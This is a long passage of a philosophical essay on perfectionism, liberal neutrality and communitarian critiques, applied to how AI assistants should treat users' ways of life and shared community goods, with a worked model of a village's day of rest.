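Political liberals want the designers of an AI to avoid ranking people's ways of life. Perfectionists think that some ways of life are better than others, and that institutions may promote the better ones for that reason. If perfectionists are right, it is a mistake for an AI to help equally with a life of friendship and a life spent playing slot machines, even if its procedure is fair.

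Perfectionists object that neutrality is undesirable, not that it is impossible. A librarian could buy as many books on astrology as on astronomy, but many people would say that she shouldn't. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, observes that critics often call neutrality an illusion because any political arrangement will favour some ways of life, and that neutralists often reply that they only meant to defend neutral justifications. That reply doesn't answer perfectionists, because they think neutral justifications leave out some of the best reasons.

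### Autonomy and good options

Raz's perfectionism begins with a value that most liberals share. Autonomous people run their own lives, and liberals often conclude that the state should therefore take no view about how they live. Raz draws the opposite conclusion:

1. To be autonomous, a person needs an adequate range of worthwhile options.
2. Autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good.
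3. Many good options will not survive without public support.
4. Therefore a state that cares about autonomy should support good options, and autonomy gives it no reason to protect bad ones.

Suppose a girl in the town could become a church organist. She needs an organ, a teacher and a congregation, none of which she can create just by choosing them. If the AI opens a weekly market and the congregation drifts away, she loses that way of life, although nobody has forbidden her to play. Losing one option may not matter much, but on Raz's view she becomes less autonomous if too few good ones remain.

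Raz thinks there are many good lives rather than one best life. People can't combine them and often can't use reason to rank them. He allows governments to coerce people only to prevent harm, including harm to the people coerced. Much of what he wants from the state is gentler than coercion, such as paying for the organ.

A neutralist can accept much of this. Under Patten's principle of evenhandedness, the town could pay for both an organ and market stalls without judging either. Raz needs the second premise to reject neutrality, because it lets the state leave out options it considers worthless. Robert George (1991), in *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz*, states this premise in moral terms, claiming that autonomy has value only in the pursuit of morally upright ends.

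Even sympathetic readers doubt this premise. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that Raz goes too far, both here and in holding that bad options make no difference to the value of autonomy. Steven Wall, a perfectionist and former student of Raz's, argues in *Autonomy and Options* that some people need access to some bad options to have an adequate range. For example, a cashier who could steal but doesn't has achieved something that a cashier under constant surveillance hasn't. If Wall is right, a state that cares about autonomy has some reason to leave bad options open, but still no reason to pay for them.

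### Reasons about the good

If friendship is good, a woman has a reason to make time for her friends, and it is not obvious why the value of friendship should stop being a reason when a government decides how to spend its money. Wall writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on perfectionism that anyone who believes we should care about one another's good has a presumption in favour of institutions that promote it. *Neutrality as a Constraint on Political Reasoning* (Grill 2012) treats neutrality as a limit on which reasons officials may use. Defenders of neutrality therefore have to explain why officials should ignore a reason that bears on their decision. In *Beyond Neutrality*, Sher (1997) examines four explanations, which appeal to the value of autonomy, respect for autonomy, the dangers of a state that takes sides, and scepticism about the good. He concludes that none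 of them justifies neutrality.

One example in the debate is a government that learns from surveys that friendship is in decline. It runs an advertising campaign to promote friendship, adds friendship to the school curriculum, and subsidises therapy and anger management for people who are unhappy because they can't keep friends. This policy is not neutral, because it aims to make lives with friends more common, and a hermit may think such lives inferior. But it hardly seems as objectionable as establishing an official church.

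A neutralist might defend the campaign by arguing that lonely people fall ill and cost the health service money. But if a cheap pill prevented the illnesses and left people just as friendless, this neutral reason would disappear, and many of us would still want the campaign. Our reason would have to be that friendship is good for people, which is the kind of reason neutralists exclude.

Metz (2025), in *Intuitions about Just Public Healthcare Versus Liberal Political Theory*, finds similar cases in public hospitals. Metz thinks a hospital should save a woman's breast even when her cancer would not spread, reattach a little toe, and remove a vestigial tail from an adult who faces no stigma. Liberals usually defend health care as useful for almost any plan of life, but none of these treatments does much for a person's ability to pursue goals in general.

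A liberal could say that the treatments serve particular goals. Reattaching a little finger, for example, helps someone play the clarinet. Metz answers that a robotic finger might serve that goal equally well, but we would still think the hospital should reattach the real one. A hospital also can't serve every goal that patients have. If it serves the most popular goals, a majority devoted to a certain shade of pink could claim its budget. It could serve the most worthwhile goals instead, but then it would no longer be neutral. Metz doesn't say whether we should give up neutrality or our intuitions about hospitals.

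A better neutralist reply is that nearly everybody wants to keep their body intact, whatever else they believe. This accounts for the toe example fairly well, but less well for the friendship campaign, which is partly for people who have stopped wanting friends.

Another objection is that such campaigns are manipulative. Waldron argues that a state that deliberately changes the costs of people's options treats them as unable to decide on the merits. Sher replies that every government shapes preferences and incentives anyway, if only by accident, so doing it deliberately takes away no more autonomy. He may be right about autonomy, but intentions also affect whether people feel insulted. A tall man at the cinema can't help blocking somebody's view, but we would resent it if he chose his seat in order to block it. Similarly, an AI assistant will influence its users whatever its designers do,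 but this does not show that the designers are entitled to steer users deliberately.

### Two readings of respect

Many neutralists think that promoting a disputed ideal is disrespectful even when the ideal is sound. Larmore, for example, holds that persons are beings who can think and act for reasons, and that we respect them by justifying political principles to them. Wall replies that respect for persons could mean either of two things:

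- *Respect for people's rational powers* requires the state to respect their capacity to examine and revise their views, and to give them valid reasons when it supports a way of life.
- *Respect for people's doctrines* requires the state to respect the views themselves, sound or not, if people reached them in a reasonable way and they are part of who those people are.

Suppose the town's AI gives a grant to the choir and none to the slot-machine club, and publishes an argument that singing together is a better way to spend an evening. This treats the gamblers with respect if respect concerns people's rational powers, since it assumes they can follow an argument and perhaps change their minds, but it may insult them if respect concerns their doctrines. Martha Nussbaum defends a version of the second view, arguing that people's doctrines are so deeply part of their search for meaning that when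 a government denigrates a doctrine, it suggests that the people who hold it are worth less than other citizens.

Wall answers that respect for doctrines supports less neutrality than it seems to. It protects only commitments that are central to someone's identity, and many people who play slot machines would stop playing without feeling they had become someone else. How much it protects also depends on how reasonable a view has to be. On a demanding standard, people must be disposed to keep the view as they learn more and reflect critically on it. Many popular views would fail this test, and the state could disfavour them. On a minimal standard, any view that comes from an effort to find meaning in life qualifies, including one based on astrology. This protects nearly everybody, but it no longer has much to do with respecting people's capacity to reason.

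This is a good argument against neutralists who base respect on rationality. But Nussbaum seems to be concerned with equal standing. A citizen might reasonably object to her government telling her that her life is second-rate, even if she has never examined it carefully.

Quong similarly objects that perfectionist policies treat citizens as less than fully capable of forming their own conceptions of the good. Wall replies that states also enforce disputed views about justice, which implies that the people who lose those disputes are mistaken, and that nobody thinks this denies their equality. But laws about justice usually protect other people, such as a thief's victims, and the hermit has no victims. It still seems more insulting to correct people for their own good than to stop them from wronging others.

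Matthew Kramer compares states that try to improve their citizens to a village busybody who hands out homemade fudge to inspire her neighbours to live properly. Tahzib replies that this begs the question, because if states have a duty to help people live well, as he and Raz believe, then how people live is the state's business. Even if the comparison fails for states, it fits an AI assistant well, because someone who asks for a train timetable has not asked for advice about their character.

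### Mistakes and losers

A state may also be wrong about what is good, or be right and promote it badly. Perfectionists can grant, for example, that an official matchmaking service might do friendship more harm than good, and that a government of bigots should not promote ideals. But Wall resists the general conclusion that no state should ever promote the good. He suggests that officials who are too incompetent or corrupt to promote the good may also be unfit to enforce justice, and that constitutional rights can limit the damage in both cases.

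Another argument against promoting the good is that it defeats itself. Will Kymlicka holds that nobody's life goes better when others run it by values that person doesn't endorse. This is convincing about prayer, since a man who prays only to avoid a fine gains little from it. Wall thinks it is less convincing elsewhere. People with no opinion about art might visit a museum because of a tax break and get something out of it. Closing off a bad option also doesn't force anybody to take a good one.

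Mistakes seem more dangerous in an AI than in a town council. A council that overrates choirs affects one town, and voters can remove it. If a company trained the same error into a widely used model, the model would repeat it in every town, and people might not notice that they were all getting the same advice. Even if perfectionists are right in principle, neutrality has some value as a precaution because it limits the reasons for which a powerful system may act on people.

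People whose view of the good loses may also complain of unfairness. Gaus's requirement that everyone have good enough reason to accept a law would rule out even a mild policy against smoking, since two smokers may both value health but disagree about whether the pleasure is worth the illness. Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, tries to answer Gaus with more modest claims about the good. For example, human relationships may not be good for everyone, since some hermits may do better without them, but it is very hard to deny that they are good for most people, if not all, and a hermit can accept this too. Mang would have the state act on judgments like this, promote many different goods, and rely on subsidies instead of bans.

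The hermit may still ask why he should pay for other people's friendships. Mang concedes that taxation is coercive, but thinks the benefit to citizens justifies it. He also thinks we should judge the state's policies together. A state that supports many goods may well maintain a quiet forest that the hermit likes. This resembles Patten's evenhandedness, except that the state may give nothing to pursuits that are bad for most people. Mang allows for rare exceptions, such as a novelist who writes best on heroin. That novelist would get no help from the state and might have grounds for complaint.

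### Neutrality among ideals that reason cannot rank

Wall has proposed a principle that keeps part of neutrality. It applies when two or more ideals are open to the people of a society, each has followers there, and none can be rationally ranked above the others. To the extent that the state promotes the good, it should then be neutral in its support for those ideals. The principle doesn't protect ideals that can be rationally ranked lower.

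Suppose the town has 9,000 to divide among a prayer group, a woodworking guild and the slot-machine club. Assume that lives of prayer and craft are both good, and that reason can't rank one above the other but ranks both above a life of gambling. The gamblers pay their taxes, respect everyone's rights and accept that honest people disagree about how to live, so they are reasonable in Rawls's sense. A town that followed Wall's principle could give 4,500 each to the prayer group and the guild and nothing to the gamblers. A political liberal who applies public reason to ordinary policies, as Quong does, could not justify giving the gamblers less on the ground that their way of life is worse. The town would need another reason, such as the debts that gamblers leave to their families.

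Rawls bases neutral treatment on people's willingness to live with others on fair terms, while Wall bases it on the merit of the ideal itself. Wall's criterion can help people whom political liberals leave out. For example, a tolerant believer who thinks that all unbelief is dishonest rejects Rawls's burdens of judgment, but her life of prayer may be as good as anyone's. If so, Wall's state would support it equally.

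Wall's principle is attractive if we can tell which ideals we cannot rank by reason, but people disagree about this as much as they disagree about the ideals. Many religious believers think that anyone who reasons properly will rank worship first. Somebody would have to decide whether they are right before an AI could apply the principle.

### Three proposals for AI

Some alignment researchers also think neutrality about values is the wrong goal, or at least not enough. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI that actively supports human flourishing. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) calls for AI systems and institutions to work with richer descriptions of what people value. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that every AI should meet certain fixed standards, whatever its users prefer.

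| Proposal | What the AI promotes | Who decides | Answer to the charge of imposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laukkonen and colleagues | Flourishing, which includes health, meaning, character and close relationships | Users and communities, choosing among many versions | People consent to the guidance, and no central body sets the standard |
| Edelman and colleagues | What people value, as distinct from impulses and slogans | The people consulted, who judge which values are wiser | Designers fix the form that values take and leave their content open |
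| Kazeev and Phan | Competent help, within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness | Those who run benchmarks, audits and safety institutes, subject to public challenge | The limits answer to external tests and serve almost any goal |

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compare most alignment research to a psychology that studies only mental illness. An AI can avoid every listed harm and still flatter its users or make them dependent. They want AI to be like a good doctor, who treats disease and promotes health but leaves the final choice to the patient. To avoid paternalism, they distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises the system to help with long-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. A parent might buy a package of values for home schooling from an educational charity,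 while another user might choose an assistant that only follows instructions.

This answers the charge of imposition well when people actually choose. It also makes the proposal less perfectionist than it sounds, because helping people towards goals they have endorsed is close to serving their informed preferences. Raz would ask what the assistant should do when someone sincerely authorises it to support a worthless life. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when, if ever, an AI may resist a user's wishes for the sake of the user's flourishing.

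Laukkonen and colleagues suggest less open-ended measurements: gains in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others, and whether users learn to do tasks by themselves. A nun who has vowed obedience might score poorly on autonomy while living exactly as she thinks she should. The researchers admit that there is no "view from nowhere", and that many people will find any given target less than ideal or even harmful.

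Edelman and colleagues compare their models of value to a grammar, which determines what counts as a sentence but not what anyone says. In the version they describe most fully, which Klingefjord and others developed, values are criteria that people use to make choices and that are "not merely instrumental". In interviews, language models asked people how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they said they would attend to things like whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience, and how her choice related to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and an algorithm used these judgments to find the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of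 Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

This is impressive agreement on such a divisive subject, but the grammar affects what people can say. It excludes getting rich as merely instrumental, although a merchant may regard a fortune as the mark of a life well spent. It also treats "follow Biblical teachings" as an ideological statement that conceals some deeper value. If a believer thinks God's command is the deepest reason there is, the interview has replaced her value with a more general one about conscience. Edelman and colleagues are right that they do not impose a single vision of flourishing, but they favour visions that people can express as things to pay attention to when they choose.

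Kazeev and Phan say more bluntly that they think human values make societies succeed or fail, and that an AI that reflected local values would often help preserve the failures. They cite survey results from Iraq and Lebanon in which fewer than half of respondents said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. An AI aligned with such opinions might coach users in bribery. They would instead have AI aim to solve people's problems competently, within limits that it may not break for the sake of better results. For example, it may not exaggerate a drug's benefits to get a patient to take it more reliably.

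Above this floor they allow much pluralism. The AI should adapt to local languages and customs and respect differences over matters such as individualism and collectivism, where no external test shows that one side is correct. Wall's principle requires neutrality in a similar middle area, but it defines that area by what reason leaves undecided rather than by what external tests do.

Kazeev and Phan also expect the floor to rule out endorsing domestic violence and caste segregation, but it is doubtful that accuracy, honesty and lawfulness can do this alone. Parents can legally hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate AI would tell a parent there that hitting is harmful, but the parent might reply that obedience is worth the harm, and no measurement can settle whether it is. Lawfulness could even favour oppression, since a state can enforce a ban on homosexuality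 uniformly and predictably. Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem. They also say that views about gender roles have no external test, so their own criterion would seem to require the AI to adapt to many such views. They need a further judgment about justice or the good to exclude the practices they find worst.

### What perfectionism offers someone who denies objective value

Perfectionists usually hold that some things are good whether or not anyone wants them. Moral error theorists deny only that there are moral truths, so they could believe that friendship makes a life better without believing that anyone is morally obliged to promote it. But people who doubt that there are objective moral facts often doubt that there are objective facts about the good life too, and those who doubt both can't accept the perfectionist's premise.

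Such a sceptic can most easily use the floor in these proposals. Kazeev and Phan describe it as "an objectivity of means, not of ends", and compare it to Rawls's primary goods. Accurate information helps a monk find a monastery and a merchant find a supplier, and we can say so without claiming that either lives well. But this gives people a reason to want accuracy and honesty only as long as these serve their goals. A fraudster would do better with an assistant that lied for him, and a sect leader might lose his followers if they could check his prophecies. An argument about means also cannot show a person that friendship is better than solitude unless they already want something that friendship brings.

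If a sceptic reads Mang's modest judgments as predictions about people's preferences, the judgments no longer support perfectionism. For example, a sceptic could read "hard-drug addiction is harmful to most people" as a prediction that most addicts will wish they had never started. That reading would support warnings and treatment programmes, but only as ways of serving people's informed preferences, which is not perfectionism. Mang himself rejects this kind of reading because he means his claims as judgments about value, not as reports of people's opinions.

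Sceptics can also promote a way of life just because they care about it, like the councillor who loves markets. A designer who loves music could build an assistant that encourages people to play. But the designer can't give users valid reasons to think that a musical life is objectively better, as respect for their rational powers would require. The designer can only describe what playing is like, predict that some people will enjoy it, and admit to loving it. Friends often recommend things this way, but it is harder to accept from a company whose assistant talks to a large part of the world, especially if the assistant doesn't mention that the recommendation is a matter of taste.

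If reason can't rank any ideals at all, the condition in Wall's principle holds for every ideal open to people in the society, so even a state that promoted the good would have to be neutral among prayer, woodwork and slot machines. A thorough error theorist would not have to accept this conclusion, since they would also deny that the state morally ought to follow Wall's principle.

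## The communitarian objection that individual preferences leave out shared goods

Perfectionists and their liberal opponents mostly argue about what is good for each person. Communitarian critics object to starting from separate persons at all. They think people get their aims from their communities, and that some of the things people value most exist only when shared. If so, an AI could learn every household's preferences perfectly and still overlook something that matters to the town.

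The philosophers whom others call communitarians have mostly rejected the label. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Communitarianism*, Alasdair MacIntyre denied ever having been a communitarian, Michael Sandel prefers "republican", and Charles Taylor calls himself a liberal. Sandel (1994), in a review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, complains that the name suggests rights should rest on whatever values prevail in a community, a view he does not hold.

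### Sandel on people and their ends

Rawls wrote in 1971 that "the self is prior to the ends which are affirmed by it". Sandel takes this to mean that a person could give up any of their aims and still be the same person. He thinks the case for neutrality depends on this view of the self. If people are essentially choosers, the state should protect their ability to choose and leave the choices to them.

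Sandel objects that some attachments are part of who a person is. A believer may never have chosen her religion or her family, and may not be able to say who she would be without them. In a chapter that Matravers and Pike (2003) reprint in *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy*, Sandel argues that someone with no such attachments would lack character and could have only thin friendships. Suppose a trader's daughter asks an old friend whether she should take over the family stall. The friend may see that she would hate the life, and years later the daughter may say that the friend knew her better than she knew herself. If deciding were only a matter of inspecting her own desires, the friend could wish her well but would have nothing to tell her.

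Will Kymlicka answers that people need only be able to question their ends one at a time. The daughter can ask whether to keep the stall while relying on her love for her parents, and later ask how much she owes them. She never has to imagine herself with no ends. Kymlicka (1988), in *Liberalism and Communitarianism*, also denies that liberals must value choosing for its own sake. If they did, someone who had made twenty marriage choices would be living a better life than someone who had never had reason to reconsider the first. People want freedom for the sake of their projects, and being committed to a project means not questioning it every day.

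This is a good answer to Sandel's claim about the self. Sandel himself accepts that people can stand back from their history and reflect on it, though he calls the distance "always precarious and provisional". So he and Kymlicka disagree mainly about how far reflection can go, and a state can protect the ability to reconsider without settling that question.

Rawls answers that his view of the person is political, not a theory of the self. If the believer loses her faith, she may feel that she has become someone else, but she still owns her house, owes her taxes and has one vote. His view relies only on this public identity. He allows that in private people may find it "simply unthinkable" to view themselves apart from their convictions.

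So neutrality doesn't presuppose a detached self, but Sandel asks why people should set aside their deepest convictions when they enter politics. His test case is Stephen Douglas, who debated slavery with Abraham Lincoln in 1858. Douglas wanted national politics to take no position on whether slavery was wrong, because people disagreed about it. Political liberals reject slavery because they regard citizens as free and equal. But American public culture in 1858 hardly treated everyone as free and equal, so a liberal there would have needed a moral argument that went beyond that culture. Rawls's reply therefore answers Sandel's objection about the self but doesn't show that politics can avoid contested moral claims.

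### Taylor on goods that exist only as shared

In the essay that Matravers and Pike include, Taylor begins with two neighbours who are each enjoying the sunshine and can each see that the other is too. When one says over the fence, "Fine weather we're having," neither learns anything, but they are now attending to the weather together. Taylor says that no list of what each neighbour knows about the other's thoughts amounts to this shared attention.

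He draws a similar distinction between goods. A *convergent good* is one that people want separately but obtain together for convenience, like the police service that Taylor received from the city of Montreal. A *common good* is one whose value consists partly in being shared, like friendship. Keba (2010), in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*, explains why even national defence is only a convergent good for Taylor. Nobody can have it alone, but its value is still the sum of each person's safety. A religious service seems different, because if 30 households each watched the same sermon at home, they would all hear it but would not have met as a congregation.

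Taylor thinks that whole cultures are goods of this kind. A remark makes sense only because a language already exists, and in his view actions likewise get their meaning from a culture. He concludes that if what people can do and become within cultures is worth having, the cultures are worth fostering too, "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves" (quoted in Rothfork's teaching notes on *Philosophical Arguments*).

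The replies to Sandel do not answer this argument, because people who can question each of their ends, or who keep their convictions out of politics, may still value things that exist only between them. Keba defends a different reply, that we can explain the worth of identity and culture through individuals. What a good requires is a separate question from why it is good. A duet requires two singers, and nobody can divide its value between them, but it might still be good only because it is good for the people who sing and hear it. Taylor has shown that some goods have to be shared, but he has not clearly shown that their value goes beyond their value to people.

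Taylor also uses an argument about choice to challenge libertarians such as Robert Nozick. People are not born able to choose a way of life. They develop that ability only in some societies, through families, schools, laws and a long history of argument. Anyone who believes people have rights because they can choose therefore has a reason to keep such a society going.

Liberals can accept most of this. *Liberalism, Communitarianism, and the Politics of Identity* cites Kymlicka's remark that if liberals really believed in abstract individuals, they would have no reason to mind when people lack the social conditions for questioning their commitments. Liberals do mind, and a state can pay for schools without ranking worship against trade. Taylor also worries that people might not make sacrifices for a state that promotes no shared way of life. A free society can't collect taxes and raise an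 army through fear, as a despot can, so it needs citizens who feel that its laws are theirs. Rawls can answer that citizens can share a devotion to justice. Taylor grants that this is a common good of a sort, but doubts it would be enough in countries less used to this kind of liberalism than the United States.

### MacIntyre on practices and traditions

MacIntyre's argument concerns how people understand what is good. In *After Virtue* (1981) he imagines teaching chess to a child who cares only about sweets, and who gets some for playing and more for winning. At first the child has every reason to cheat. In time, MacIntyre hopes, the child will begin to care about the kind of analysis and imagination that chess calls for, and then cheating would defeat the child's purpose in playing. The child could get sweets in many other ways, but these other goods can be had only from chess and games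 like it, and only people with some experience of such games can recognise those goods.

MacIntyre calls a complex cooperative activity with such goods a *practice*. Farming, medicine and music are practices, and a *tradition* is partly a long argument about what they are for. On this view, people learn what is worth wanting by taking part in practices, rather than starting with preferences and looking for activities to satisfy them. His later work also stresses dependence. According to *Charles Taylor's Langue Parole and Alasdair MacIntyre's Networks of Giving and Receiving*, MacIntyre thinks people learn to reason for themselves through relationships in which they may owe far more than they received, sometimes to people who will never repay them.

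Critics of MacIntyre usually object to his politics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism* says that his ideal of a local community, whose members simply take up the roles it gives them, is poorly suited to large industrial societies. Kymlicka's reply also has some force here, since a farmer's son can use what he has learned from music or religion to ask whether he should farm. That reply answers the idea that a role settles how someone should live, but not the idea that goods make sense only within some practice, because the son still reasons with what practices have taught him.

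In his later work, Rawls concedes part of MacIntyre's point by taking his political values from democratic public culture, which is itself a tradition. This makes him less vulnerable to the charge of pretending to stand outside history.

### One model for each person

Russell's plan for a separate model of each person does not assume the detached self that Sandel criticizes, because a model can record that a believer would rather lose her house than her faith. The plan can also include shared goods, because the preferences it models are about complete futures. A person can prefer a future in which her congregation meets to one in which 30 households watch a sermon at home.

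Russell told Gardels that a machine adding up utilities would reflect people's communitarian values. He is right if the models record what people want for the community as well as for themselves. Taylor could still object that the machine counts a language or a religion only as something that individuals want. But that is the disputed question about the duet, and a designer could reasonably side with Keba.

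A more practical difficulty is that people's preferences about shared activities depend on what others do. A household may want to sing only if its neighbours sing, and the neighbours may be waiting to see whether it does. Household $i$'s utility then has the form $U_i(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, where $x_j$ is what household $j$ does, so a machine cannot learn what household $i$ wants by watching only that household.

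MacIntyre's argument suggests another difficulty. Suppose a new robot can cook by itself, and the worshippers have to decide whether using it on the day of rest counts as work. Their past behaviour doesn't settle this, because nobody has had such a robot before. The answer depends on what the rest is for, which they will probably debate, drawing on their scriptures and clergy. A machine could try to predict the outcome, but to do that well it would have to follow the reasoning, and the worshippers might not accept its prediction in place of their own debate.

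### When everyone wants an exception

Some ways of life depend on many people refraining from the same thing. Imagine a village of 60 households whose religion forbids all work on the day of rest. Each household gains 0.5 units of utility for every household that keeps the day, including itself. Each would also gain 3 units from getting some job done that day.

| What happens | Each household that keeps the day | Each household that works | Total for the village |
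|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the day | 30 | – | 1,800 |
| One household works | 29.5 | 32.5 | 1,773 |
| Half the households work | 15 | 18 | 990 |
| Everyone works | – | 3 | 180 |

Whatever the others do, a household gains 2.5 units by working. But all of them would much rather live under the rule than without it, since 30 is far more than 3. In general, if keeping the day is worth $b$ to each of $n$ households and an exception is worth $g$ to the household that makes it, this conflict arises whenever

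$$b < g < nb.$$

Suppose households share a day of rest, and each has an AI assistant that does what its owner asks. On that day, one household asks its assistant to arrange a delivery, another to run the workshop for an hour, and each assistant correctly judges that its owner will be better off. After enough of these requests, there is no longer a day of rest, although nobody wanted this result and no assistant acted against its owner's wishes.

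A machine that adds up everyone's utilities would refuse the first request, because one household would gain 2.5 while the other 59 would lose a total of 29.5. It would therefore protect a communal practice that separate assistants would destroy, so Russell's remark holds even in this hard case.

However, the machine has to learn that the households value the rule, and their requests are poor evidence of this. Suppose it starts with a 50 per cent probability that a certain household values the shared day, and otherwise the household cares nothing for it. Under the formula for imperfect choices with $\beta = 1$, a household that values the day asks for an exception about 92 per cent of the time, and one that doesn't asks about 95 per cent of the time. A request therefore lowers the probability that the household values the day only from 50 to 49 per cent. If the machine instead let the household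 choose for the whole village, and the household chose the rule, the probability would rise to about 95 per cent. A machine that learned only from everyday requests could end the practice before it had good evidence that people valued it.

The filters that protect minorities from hostile neighbours can also do harm here. Dworkin's filter removes preferences about how other people live. Applied strictly, it would count the 0.5 units a household gains from its own rest and ignore the 29.5 it gains from everyone else's. The machine would then let all 60 households work, since the 3 units each gains from working exceed 0.5. The filter divides "our keeping the day together" into my part and yours and ignores yours, which is very close to the mistake Taylor describes.

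A liberal can suggest that all 60 villagers bind themselves by agreeing that their assistants will refuse requests for work on the day of rest. This respects everybody's choice, and people often do something like it when they join a monastery or a strike. But some exceptions are justified, and somebody has to recognise them. Jewish law sets the Sabbath aside to save a life, so the exception depends on the reason for the work. The adding machine would also allow an exception worth more than 30 units, but it counts only the strength of the desire, so it would let a household work for an exceptionally profitable sale as readily as for a sick child.

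Keeping the day also means less if the assistants make work impossible, just as a fast means less when the food is locked away. Taylor's contrast between free and despotic societies applies here on a small scale. The villagers used to keep the day because they thought of the rule as their own, but their children may come to think of it as a setting on a machine. An assistant that reminded a household of its promise and then let the household decide would protect the practice less reliably but might preserve more of its point.

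### Norms tied to social roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach related conclusions in alignment research. They argue that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence but a poor alignment target. Some social influence on preferences is superficial, as when people follow a custom for convenience, but some is part of what people care about, as with a parent's concern for a child. Preferences can also change without becoming better informed, as when people adapt to oppression or addiction. Deciding which preferences an AI should serve then requires appealing to something beyond the preferences themselves.

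Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that developers who say they train AI on preferences often do something different. The people paid to compare answers usually judge which one is more helpful or less harmful. They are applying a standard, and their judgment can differ from what they would enjoy. For instance, even if most users liked an AI that wrote stories copied from living writers, this would not show that the AI ought to do it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that those writers might have a veto.

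In their view, each AI system should follow norms that suit its social role, and the people it affects should negotiate those norms. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A personal assistant should admit uncertainty about what its owner wants, help with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, put the owner's values ahead of passing requests when the two conflict, and refuse to harm others. In the village, such an assistant would have a reason to hesitate before arranging the delivery, because both its owner and the neighbours value the shared day.

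Norms for roles sound like something MacIntyre would approve of, since they describe how to do a particular job well. But the ideal assistant in this proposal is recognisably liberal. If a novice asked it whether to leave his monastery, it would explain the options and stay agnostic about which was best, while many monasteries would want it to send him to the abbot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that a monastery's assistant may have different norms, because they want many standards for many systems. That leaves open who negotiates the monastery's norms and whether the novice has a say.

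Existing norms may also depend on human limits. A town may let anyone write to the council as often as they like because writing a letter takes an evening. If every household's AI can send a thousand letters in a morning, following that norm will make it useless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sensibly want AI systems to adapt as norms evolve, but somebody then has to decide when a norm no longer serves its purpose.

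Their proposal rests on contractualism, the view that norms have authority because people with different interests could fairly agree to them. Taylor might say that this treats the norms as a convergent good, like a police service. They seem aware of the problem, since they write that "we had better make sure that a 'we' exists to endorse them".

Later work has developed both parts of the proposal. Gabriel and Keeling's 2025 argument for principles produced by a fair process is close to the contractualist part. *Full-Stack Alignment*, which Tan Zhi-Xuan also co-wrote, develops the part about values, though the interviews it describes are still with one person at a time. People can describe shared goods in these interviews, but they don't work out together what their practice requires, as the worshippers would when arguing about the robot.

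### A separate AI for each community

If no single set of norms suits everyone, each community could have its own AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think little is lost if each party runs its own system, as long as the systems hardly affect anyone else. The village's AI would then protect the day of rest, and an AI in the next valley could run a market seven days a week.

Nozick proposed a similar arrangement for societies in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that any one society could be best for everybody, citing people as different as Moses and Frank Sinatra. His utopia is a framework in which people form whatever communities they like, provided nobody has to join and anybody may leave. The communities need not be libertarian. One could ban private property or require daily prayer, though Nozick would not allow a state to impose either rule on everyone within its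 borders.

The framework accommodates shared goods in a way that individual assistants do not, because a community can enforce the restraint that its way of life needs. Liberal rights also help. *Liberalism, Communitarianism, and the Politics of Identity* reports Allen Buchanan's argument that these rights protect communities, and that the real threat to communities comes from totalitarian states. But the framework works best where communities can live apart. It would not have helped the town with its square, since three AIs, each serving a different group, would still have to agree on which group got the square each week.

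#### Whether free exit is neutral

A right to leave applies equally to every community, so it is neutral in treatment. It is also neutral in justification by Patten's definition, because the usual reason for it, that nobody should have to live by a religion they no longer believe, doesn't rank one religion above another. But its effects are very unequal. A chess club loses little when a member leaves, while a farming colony that holds its property in common may collapse when its young people go. A religion that regards leaving as a grave sin has to accept a rule that protects people who leave.

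The terms of exit matter as much as the right to leave. Suppose the 60 households own land worth 6 million in common. If each household that leaves can take its share of 100,000, the village will lose a third of that wealth when 20 households leave. If they can take nothing, they are free to go but may have nowhere to live. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that men whom a Hutterite colony had expelled after they joined another church had no right to a share of its assets. That ruling helps colonies survive but exposes members who dissent to heavy financial loss. A compromise, such as giving those who leave enough money to live on for a year, would be fairer than either extreme, but choosing it requires a judgment about fairness that the framework cannot supply by itself.

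Sandel's argument also applies to the right to leave a community. Someone whose religion and family are part of who she is does not leave them the way she would switch telephone companies. The right to leave is worth having, but it doesn't show that everyone who stays has consented.

#### Who speaks for a community

An AI that serves a village needs a way to find out what the village wants. Suppose the elders want it to refuse questions about other religions, most households would let it answer, and the founder wrote nothing on the subject. Whether the AI follows the elders or the majority, it takes a side in a dispute among the villagers.

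Larger communities have the same problem. In the 1990s several Asian officials defended "Asian values" against Western criticism, and Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore said that communitarian values suited Asians better than American individualism did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it was easy, and in most cases right, to dismiss this as a self-serving defence of authoritarian government. Other people in the region disagreed with their leaders but still valued community, and some argued that democratic rights in Singapore would strengthen people's ties to their families and nation. An AI that accepted an official account of what Singaporeans valued would have missed these views.

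Russell's approach has an advantage here, because a machine that models each person doesn't need anyone to speak for the village and would discover that some villagers disagree with the elders. If communities have their own AIs, those AIs should probably still learn from each member individually, and treat the elders as authorities only on matters that members are willing to leave to them.

#### What happens to dissenters

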